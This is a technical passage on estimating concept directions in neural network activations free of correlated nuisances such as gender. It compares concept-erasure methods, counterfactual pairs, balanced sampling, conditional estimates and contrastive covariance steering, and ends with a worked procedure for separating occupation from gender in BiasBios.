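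In a second test, the model had to decide which of two professions a pronoun referred to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of three Llama models, but its performance fell as the researchers applied it to more layers. They acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort activations because it prioritizes preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label over keeping changes to the activations small. They also acknowledge that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

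### Joint Subspace Estimation

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) try to separate the attributes before removing anything, instead of protecting the measured covariance with the task. Their method, JSE, fits two logistic regressions at once, one for the task and one for the attribute to remove. It minimises the sum of their losses while keeping their weight vectors at right angles.

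Requiring the two directions to be at right angles can correct the tilt caused by correlated labels. In the additive model at ρ = 0.9, separate regressions for occupation and gender give directions that each lean towards the other attribute, so the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. If we simplify the mathematics by using least squares instead of logistic regression, the best pair at right angles is exactly u and v.

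This depends on the two vectors having the same length. Suppose the gender vector is twice as long as the occupation vector and the noise has variance 0.25. Without the constraint, changing the gender moves the occupation score 1.3 times as far as changing the occupation does. With the constraint, changing the gender still moves the score half as far as changing the occupation does. The sum of the losses favours the attribute that is easier to read, so the gender direction stays closer to the true one and the occupation direction keeps more of the tilt.

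One vector may not capture an attribute completely, so JSE repeats the fit in two nested loops:

1. Fit the pair of regressions. If the task vector passes a statistical test, remove its direction from the activations and fit the pair again.
2. When no further task vector passes, test the current vector for the attribute to remove. If it passes, save it.
3. Remove all the saved vectors from the original activations and return to step 1. Stop when no new vector for the attribute passes.

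The inner loop removes the task directions temporarily, which keeps them out of the estimates for the other attribute. The method removes only the saved vectors from the final activations.

The method depends on tests that can attribute each direction to the right concept. Checking whether a direction predicts the task is not enough, because gender still predicts occupation through v after the inner loop has removed u. A test that accepted any predictive direction would count v as a task direction, and the outer loop would have no gender information left to find.

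Holstege and colleagues report that JSE identified and separated the concepts better than earlier removal methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. JSE does not guarantee linear guardedness. If it removes only v, as intended, a probe can still predict gender from occupation, for the same reason as with TC-LEACE.

### When the attributes are not at right angles

JSE's constraint assumes that the network's directions for the two attributes are orthogonal. Holstege and colleagues offer a weaker interpretation, in which the attributes may overlap but each occupies enough dimensions for JSE to find orthogonal parts that still predict the labels. Finding such parts can be enough for classification, but it does not show that either part represents the whole attribute.

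*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) orthogonalises the concept activation vectors of trained image networks, using the networks' activations and a label for every concept on every image. The additive model shows why the choice of orthogonalisation method matters.

With u and v at right angles and ρ = 0.9, the differences of means are u + 0.8v for occupation and v + 0.8u for gender. The simplest correction is to subtract from the occupation direction its component along the gender direction. This gives a vector proportional to u − 0.8v, where the leakage is as large as before but has the opposite sign, because the gender direction also contained occupation. Rotating both vectors away from each other by the same amount, until they are at right angles, recovers the directions u and v exactly.

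The second correction also fails if the network's own directions overlap. Suppose the labels are balanced and u and v have a cosine of 0.5. The differences of means are already the network's true directions, so rotating them until they are at right angles moves each one 15 degrees away from its true direction. Changing the gender then moves the occupation score by 0.27 of the occupation gap instead of 0.5. This improves detection but, as with the discriminant earlier, makes steering worse.

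Researchers cannot determine from the cosine between two estimated directions whether the underlying vectors overlap or the labels are correlated. A cosine of 0.5 could come from vectors with an overlap of 0.5 and balanced labels, or from orthogonal vectors and labels that agree on about 63% of examples.

Suppose occupation and gender have overlapping unit directions u and v, with cosine g. The occupation score that ignores gender uses the weights u − gv, and the gender score that ignores occupation uses v − gu. These weight vectors have a cosine of −g, so a method that requires orthogonal weight vectors cannot return both unless it adds unrelated directions to them, which adds noise.

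Even the correct reading direction loses some signal. Klein measured a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 between the food and service directions on CEBaB, so removing the food direction from a unit-length service direction would leave a length of 0.76 to 0.56. In the additive model with noise of variance 0.09, a cosine of 0.83 lowers the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.91.

The lost part may be meaningful. For example, food and service could share a direction for general approval, which is part of what a reviewer says about both. Removing all of v also removes this shared part from service. Removing only the part of v orthogonal to u leaves service intact, but food sentiment can still move the activation along u. No choice of orthogonal vectors avoids this trade-off, because the shared part belongs to both attributes.

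Whether two directions are orthogonal also depends on how the activations are scaled. LEACE and SPLINCE rescale the activations to have equal variance in every direction before measuring angles, but JSE does not. Holstege and colleagues point out that SPLINCE reduces to LEACE when the two covariances are orthogonal after this rescaling, but not necessarily when they are orthogonal before it.

### Choosing between the methods

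The last column gives the effect of changing gender on the remaining occupation score, divided by the effect of changing occupation. The values assume the additive model with u and v orthogonal and equal in length, and ρ = 0.9.

| Method | Labels needed | What the method ensures | Remaining effect of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Removed attribute | No linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess | −0.8 |
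| SPLINCE | Both | The same, with the task covariance unchanged | −0.8 |
| TC-LEACE | Both, on the same examples | No linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess within a task class | 0 |
| JSE | Both, on the same examples | The removed directions are at right angles to the estimated task directions | 0 |
| Orthogonalised vectors, subtracting one from the other | Both | The two directions are at right angles | −0.8 |
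| Orthogonalised vectors, rotating both equally | Both | The two directions are at right angles | 0 |

The guarantees for LEACE, SPLINCE and TC-LEACE are exact only on the data used to fit them, and they cover only linear predictors. JSE and the orthogonalised vectors reach 0 because this example satisfies their assumptions.

LEACE is suitable if the aim is linear guardedness, which means stopping linear classifiers from inferring gender, even through occupation. SPLINCE has the same aim and is worth considering when the classifier cannot be refitted, if someone checks whether it exaggerates the task signal. Linear guardedness is the wrong target when the labels are correlated and the aim is an occupation score that stays the same when only the gender changes. TC-LEACE fits that aim better and does not require the two attributes to be orthogonal, but it needs enough female surgeons and male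 nurses to estimate the gender difference within each occupation.

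## Balanced data, counterfactual pairs and conditional estimates

Researchers can also keep a nuisance out of a direction while estimating the direction, instead of correcting for it afterwards. This requires examples in which the target varies and the nuisance does not. Researchers can edit texts to produce such examples, change the mix of examples, or compare only examples with the same nuisance value.

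### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Park and colleagues define a concept direction through counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. For each pair, they subtract the model's output vector for the first word from its vector for the second. A vector represents the concept if all these differences are positive multiples of it. Unlike a probe, this definition keeps "male" out of a French direction even if most French texts are about men, because it compares each French word with its English translation.

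They give a similar definition for the text that precedes a word, with pairs such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The second text must make a female word more likely to come next. Given that word's gender, the probabilities of separable attributes, such as its language, must be the same for both texts. They acknowledge that prompts meeting this definition are hard to find, and build these directions from word pairs instead. Most researchers average the differences between paired texts, whether or not the differences are parallel.

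The additive model shows what the subtraction does. Take two biographies that differ only in occupation, so that N is the same in both:

x₁ − x₀ = (u + Nv + ε₁) − (Nv + ε₀) = u + (ε₁ − ε₀)

The gender term cancels for men and for women. It therefore doesn't matter if 90% of the pairs are about men.

According to *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), the average difference over equally weighted pairs equals the difference of means between the two sets of texts. The improvement comes from the texts, because pairing gives both classes the same mix of men and women.

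Pairing also reduces noise, since the two texts in a pair share a topic, a style and usually a length. If 90% of the noise variance is common to both texts, 10 pairs estimate the direction as precisely as 100 unrelated examples in each class. This is one reason researchers can work with small sets of pairs.

### How researchers make pairs, and how edits go wrong

The most controlled pairs are single words or short templates. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) added 23 concepts to the 27 that Park and colleagues used, with 50 pairs for each. Its pairs hold word class, word structure and word frequency fixed.

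Templates extend this to whole sentences. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied three reasons for a model to decline a request: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. They had another language model find the phrase responsible and replace it with one of the opposite kind. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" becomes ambiguous without "2006", because several films have that title. "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" becomes unanswerable when the title is replaced with an invented one.

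When an attribute runs through a whole text, people or language models have to rewrite the text, as crowdworkers did for the restaurant reviews in CEBaB. *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) instead generates the second text of each pair by steering a model along a concept direction. This is somewhat circular, because the steering direction may already be contaminated.

Unintended changes distort a direction most when they are similar in every pair. Deleting "2006" also shortens the question, so a direction built only from deletions would partly reflect question length. Itai and colleagues avoid this by also using pairs that replace the film's title with an ambiguous one. Their harmful requests are harder to match with harmless ones. In one pair, a tutorial on picking a lock becomes one on drafting a weekly meal plan, so the subject changes along with the harm. If the harmful requests are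 mostly about crime and the harmless ones mostly about household tasks, the average difference will include that change of subject.

Language models also make consistent errors when they rewrite text, such as correcting typos. Reber and colleagues cancelled the effect of these corrections by rewriting each text twice. They also used the second rewrite as a test. If a rewrite changed only sentiment, reversing it should restore the original distribution of reward scores, but in their data the distribution shifted.

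They applied double rewriting to reward scores, but it would also cancel a constant change in activations. Averaging over equal numbers of edits in each direction would do the same. Neither method works if the unwanted change depends on the direction of the edit, as it did when Klein's negation edits changed the strength of an opinion.

Changes that vary from pair to pair mostly cancel when the differences are averaged, but some other methods don't cancel them. Sood proposes taking the principal components of the pair differences, which are the directions where the differences have the largest squared length. Suppose each edit also lengthens or shortens the text at random, so the differences are u + 2w and u − 2w equally often, where u and w are perpendicular unit vectors for the concept and for length. The average difference is u, but the first principal component is w, because squaring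 removes the opposite signs that cancel in the average.

Sood's framework includes several checks that would catch this:

- Divide the pairs into random halves, estimate the direction from each half and compare the results.
- Compare directions from different templates or subject areas.
- Check that the direction tracks human ratings of the concept.
- Measure how length, sentiment, topic and text probability change in each pair, and test whether these changes are correlated with the pair's score.

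If a concept fails, Sood recommends concluding that the model has no clean direction for it. In the last check, researchers should also look at the average change in each attribute. If every edit removes exactly one word, for example, the change in length is constant and cannot correlate with anything, but it still enters the average difference.

### A comparison of paired and unmatched examples

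Itai and colleagues tested whether their pairs produced better directions than unmatched datasets did. They took the two unmatched classes from separate sources, as earlier work on refusal had done with harmful instructions from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They used 64 pairs for each reason to decline in the paired version. They then scaled each direction to unit length, added or subtracted 16 times that vector in the model Qwen3-4B, and counted how often the model declined to answer 256 test questions of each kind.

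The directions from pairs changed the model's behaviour more for each of the three reasons, whether the researchers added or subtracted them. Contamination could produce this result because, when the vector's length is fixed, any component along a nuisance reduces the component along the target. A leakage of 1 reduces the target component to 71% of the vector's length.

However, the test favours the paired directions because Itai and colleagues built the test questions from the same templates as the pairs. The unmatched directions might have done better on ordinary questions. The experiment also measures only the strength of the intended effect, which can be high even when the vector is contaminated. Checking whether steering also changed the subject or style of the answers would test for contamination more directly.

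No published experiment appears to have compared counterfactual pairs, balanced samples and conditional estimates on the same task. In theory, the methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed. A well-edited pair holds fixed everything the edit doesn't change, including attributes nobody has thought of, while balanced samples and conditional estimates hold fixed only the attributes the researcher has labelled.

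### Balancing the sample

Someone with labels for both attributes can balance the sample without editing any text. For example, a sample of 2,000 biographies with an agreement rate of 0.9 might have 900 male surgeons, 100 female surgeons, 100 male nurses and 900 female nurses.

Subsampling keeps 100 biographies from each group and discards the other 1,600. Reweighting keeps every biography but weights it in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so a female surgeon counts nine times as much as a male one. Both methods bring the agreement rate to 0.5, so the difference of means has no gender component in the additive model.

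Reweighting is less dependable for classifiers. As the four-point example showed, the max-margin direction depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on how many copies of them the data contains. Logistic regression on separable data approaches that direction whatever the weights, if it is trained for long enough without a penalty. The weights therefore help only if the researcher adds a penalty or stops early. Subsampling can still help, because removing examples can change which ones lie nearest.

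The remaining option is to fill the small groups with new examples. Researchers can collect more biographies of female surgeons and male nurses, or edit the nuisance attribute, gender, in the biographies they have. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every biography brings the agreement rate to exactly 0.5, even if the original sample contains only male surgeons and female nurses. But the copy of a male surgeon's biography keeps his specialism and any other trace of gender that the edit missed, so those stay correlated with occupation.

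New examples can also introduce a new confound. In Devbunova's four-cell training for evaluation awareness, both deployment cells came from one collection of chats, so a prompt's source still revealed its label.

### The conditional estimate

The conditional estimate compares surgeons with nurses among men, does the same among women, and averages the two results. Write μ₁₀ for the mean activation of examples with T = 1 and N = 0, here the female surgeons, and likewise for the other groups:

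d_c = ½[(μ₁₁ − μ₀₁) + (μ₁₀ − μ₀₀)]

In the additive model, the four means are

μ₁₁ = u + v, μ₁₀ = u, μ₀₁ = v, μ₀₀ = 0

Both differences equal u, so their average also equals u at any agreement rate below 1. The formula gives the same result as reweighting the data and then taking a difference of means, because both methods place the average surgeon halfway between the average male surgeon and the average female surgeon.

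A regression does the same job. Instead of predicting labels from activations, as a probe does, it predicts each entry of the activation from both labels:

x = a + T·b + N·c + residual

Least squares gives b = u and c = v in the additive model. Leaving out N would give the contaminated direction u + (2ρ − 1)v, because the coefficient on T would then include the effect of the average difference in gender.

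The two estimators differ slightly when the groups have unequal sizes, because regression gives more weight to the more precise comparison. With all the surgeons and nurses in BiasBios, it gives 46% of the weight to the comparison among men and 54% to the comparison among women. Adding the term T·(N − ½) to the regression makes b exactly equal to d_c.

Regression is more practical when there are several nuisances. With three binary nuisances, the conditional estimate needs examples of all sixteen combinations of concept and nuisance labels. Regression works even when some combinations have no examples, provided that no label is predictable from the others and the effects of the attributes are additive.

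### What correlated labels cost in precision

A conditional estimate removes the bias but increases the random error, because it relies on the small groups. If each entry of the activation has noise variance σ², the error variance of d_c is

¼σ²(1/900 + 1/100 + 1/100 + 1/900) = σ²/180

A balanced sample of n examples, with n/4 in each group, has an error variance of 4σ²/n. This equals the error variance from the 2,000 correlated biographies when n = 720, so they are as informative as 720 balanced ones. Subsampling keeps only 400 biographies, which makes the standard error 34% larger. At an agreement rate of 0.99, the 720 and 400 drop to 79 and 40.

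The table shows how this affects detection for activations with 2,304 entries and noise of variance 0.09 in each entry. The last column gives the AUROC for occupation on new examples with uncorrelated labels. The true direction u would score 0.99.

| Method | As precise as this many balanced examples | Leakage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, 2,000 correlated examples | 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
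| Subsampling to 100 per group | 400 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Conditional estimate | 720 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means, 2,000 balanced examples | 2,000 | 0 | 0.98 |

These values assume equal noise in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the values will differ from model to model. The conditional estimate uses every example, and the average over many random subsamples would approach it, so there is little reason to prefer a single subsample for a difference of means.

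Nine tenths of the error variance comes from the two groups of 100. Adding 100 female surgeons and 100 male nurses to the sample would make it as informative as 1,309 balanced examples, up from 720. Adding 100 male surgeons and 100 female nurses instead would raise that number only to 727.

### When these estimates fail

If the labels always match, μ₁₀ and μ₀₁ do not exist, so the conditional differences cannot be computed. A regression then has no unique solution, but software may return one anyway. A common default is the solution with the smallest weights, which splits u + v equally between the two labels. The "occupation" vector is then (u + v)/2, which points the same way as the contaminated difference of means.

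Errors in the nuisance labels can bring back much of the leakage. Suppose 5% of the gender labels in the sample of 2,000 are wrong. The group labelled as male nurses then contains 95 of the 100 male nurses and 45 of the 900 female nurses. The group labelled as female surgeons is mixed in the same way. In the additive model, this gives the conditional estimate a leakage of 0.32. The leakage is 0.08 with 1% of labels wrong and 0.49 with 10%. Subsampling and reweighting have the same problem because they use the same labels.

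The target may also have a different effect at each value of the nuisance. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found this for truth and negation. They took true and false statements on six topics and negated each by inserting "not", which filled all four combinations of truth and polarity (whether a statement contains "not"). They then used least squares to fit activations from Llama-3-8B with the equation

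a = μ + τ·g + τp·q

Here τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, p is 1 for statements without "not" and −1 for statements with it, and μ is the average for statements of the same topic and polarity. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction that reverses when the statement is negated.

In this equation, moving from false to true changes the activation by 2(g + q) for statements without "not" and by 2(g − q) for statements with it. The conditional estimate is the average, 2g. A direction fitted only to statements without "not" also contains q, and Bürger and colleagues found that it did not accurately separate true from false negated statements. The direction g separated true from false statements of both kinds, with an AUROC of 0.98.

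Text probability may be part of q, because its correlation with truth in Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities changed sign when the statements were negated. If so, averaging over polarity would cancel most of it, but not all, because the two correlations differed in size.

The average was useful here, but if surgeons differed from nurses in one way among men and in an unrelated way among women, it would describe neither difference. Researchers should therefore examine both differences before averaging them. In small samples, the cosine between the two estimates is a poor guide to whether the true differences match. With 900 and 100 examples in each comparison and the noise used in the table, the cosine would be only about 0.3 even if both true differences were u. Testing the direction estimated from men on women, and the reverse, is more informative.

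A conditional estimate also cannot correct for a nuisance that nobody has labelled. If surgeons' biographies mostly come from hospital websites and nurses' from university pages, comparing people of the same gender leaves that difference in place.

Changing the sample does not remove overlap either, which is probably why edits about food still changed the service scores after Klein's balanced training. The orthogonality-based methods in the previous section address overlap, but they also change the direction.

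### Contrastive covariance steering

Some methods try to remove nuisances without labels for them. The most recent is contrastive covariance steering (CCS), which Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. It requires labelled examples of several concepts. It assumes that a topic or style will vary in many of the classes, while the target concept sets one class apart.

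The method has three steps:

1. Average the activations of each class, then average these class means to get an overall mean. Subtract the overall mean from the target class's mean to get a first direction, δ.
2. For any direction, measure the scatter of each class, which is the average squared distance of its activations from the overall mean along that direction. Find the k directions at right angles to each other in which the target's scatter exceeds r times the average scatter of the other classes by the most.
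3. Project δ onto those k directions and steer with the result.

The additive model shows when this helps. Suppose the target class is surgeons, 90% of whom are men, and the other classes are many half-male occupations, each with its own direction. Then δ is u + 0.4v. Gender varies as much in the other classes as among surgeons, so the method gives gender less weight. With k = 1 and little noise, the leakage falls from 0.40 to 0.35 at r = 1 and to 0.12 at r = 10, so the result depends heavily on r.

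CCS cannot separate occupation from gender if surgeons and nurses are the only classes, the two classes are equal in size, and the agreement rate is 0.9. The overall mean is then halfway between the classes in both attributes, so the two classes have identical scatter in every direction and the comparison in step 2 is uninformative. CCS would also keep any nuisance found only in the target class, such as a format that no other class uses, because nothing distinguishes it from the concept.

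Xenos and colleagues tested the method by deliberately skewing the topics in the training data. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and grouped the training instructions into five topics. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. They scored the steered text from 0 to 2, combining how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

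| Direction | Topic labels needed | Score with the skewed topics |
|---|---|---|
| δ, without projection | No | 0.306 |
| CCS | No | 0.543 |
| δ with the topic direction removed | Yes | 0.583 |

Without the skew, δ scored 0.565. With the skew, δ had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, compared with 0.071 for CCS. This is good evidence that the method can remove a strong nuisance without labels for it, although the evidence covers only one kind of nuisance and ten concepts.

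In the main experiments, CCS scored higher than six other steering methods in all twelve combinations of three models and four subject areas. Human raters ranked the methods they saw in the same order as the automatic judge. On AxBench, asking the model to include the concept worked better than steering. These results measure the quality of steered text, not leakage. The projection also improved AxBench scores without a planted topic, so some of the gain may come from removing noise. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, but CCS with fixed values still beat the other steering methods in ten of the twelve cases.

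In a test on twenty concepts, adding five to ten other classes gave most of the benefit, and performance fell slightly as the number rose from twenty to fifty. Xenos and colleagues caution that estimating scatter requires enough examples of each concept.

### A procedure for surgeons and nurses

Counterfactual pairs are a poor way to estimate the surgeon direction. Changing "surgeon" to "nurse" in a biography leaves the surgeon's degrees, operations and employers in place, so the direction might represent little more than the job title. Rewriting those details too would change much else. Gender is easier to edit, so a sensible plan is to compute a conditional estimate of the occupation direction from real biographies and test it on pairs edited for gender.

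1. **Count the four groups.** In BiasBios the small groups are the 1,972 female surgeons and the 1,735 male nurses. Check a sample of the gender labels by hand, especially in these two groups, where errors do the most damage.

2. **Set aside a balanced test set.** Taking 400 biographies from each group leaves 1,572 female surgeons and 1,335 male nurses for training. Make sure that no person appears in both sets.

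3. **Compute the conditional estimate.** Average the activations in each training group, subtract nurses from surgeons among men and among women, and average the two differences. The training data are as informative as about 10,400 balanced biographies, compared with 5,340 after subsampling. For a classifier, subsample or reweight the groups, and use a penalty if reweighting.

4. **Test each half on the other.** Use the direction from men to classify women, and the reverse. If either does much worse than on its own gender, report the two directions separately instead of averaging them.

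5. **Measure accuracy and leakage on the test set.** AUROC on balanced data gives no reward for reading gender. Then check whether the score ranks men above women among surgeons and among nurses, and how often a female surgeon scores above a male nurse.

6. **Edit the gender.** Swap the gender in the test biographies in both directions, then compute CF_N, the average shift as a share of the gap between surgeons and nurses, and compare it with the effect of placebo edits. A CF_N within 0.08 of zero would match Klein's most accurate probes after balanced training.

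7. **Interpret the two tests together.** If men outscore women in the same occupation but the edits have no effect, the score may be responding to specialism or to another difference between their biographies. If the edits do move the score, overlap is the likely cause, because the training comparison already held gender fixed.

8. **Correct for overlap according to the use.** For a detector, remove the differences between men and women in each occupation from the activations and fit the probe again. For steering, keep the conditional estimate, since subtracting the overlap would push the activation away from "male". Then check whether the steered texts change gender.

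9. **Repeat the tests for other likely nuisances.** Length, specialism and source website are good candidates. If one of them leaks, add its label to the regression and estimate the direction again.
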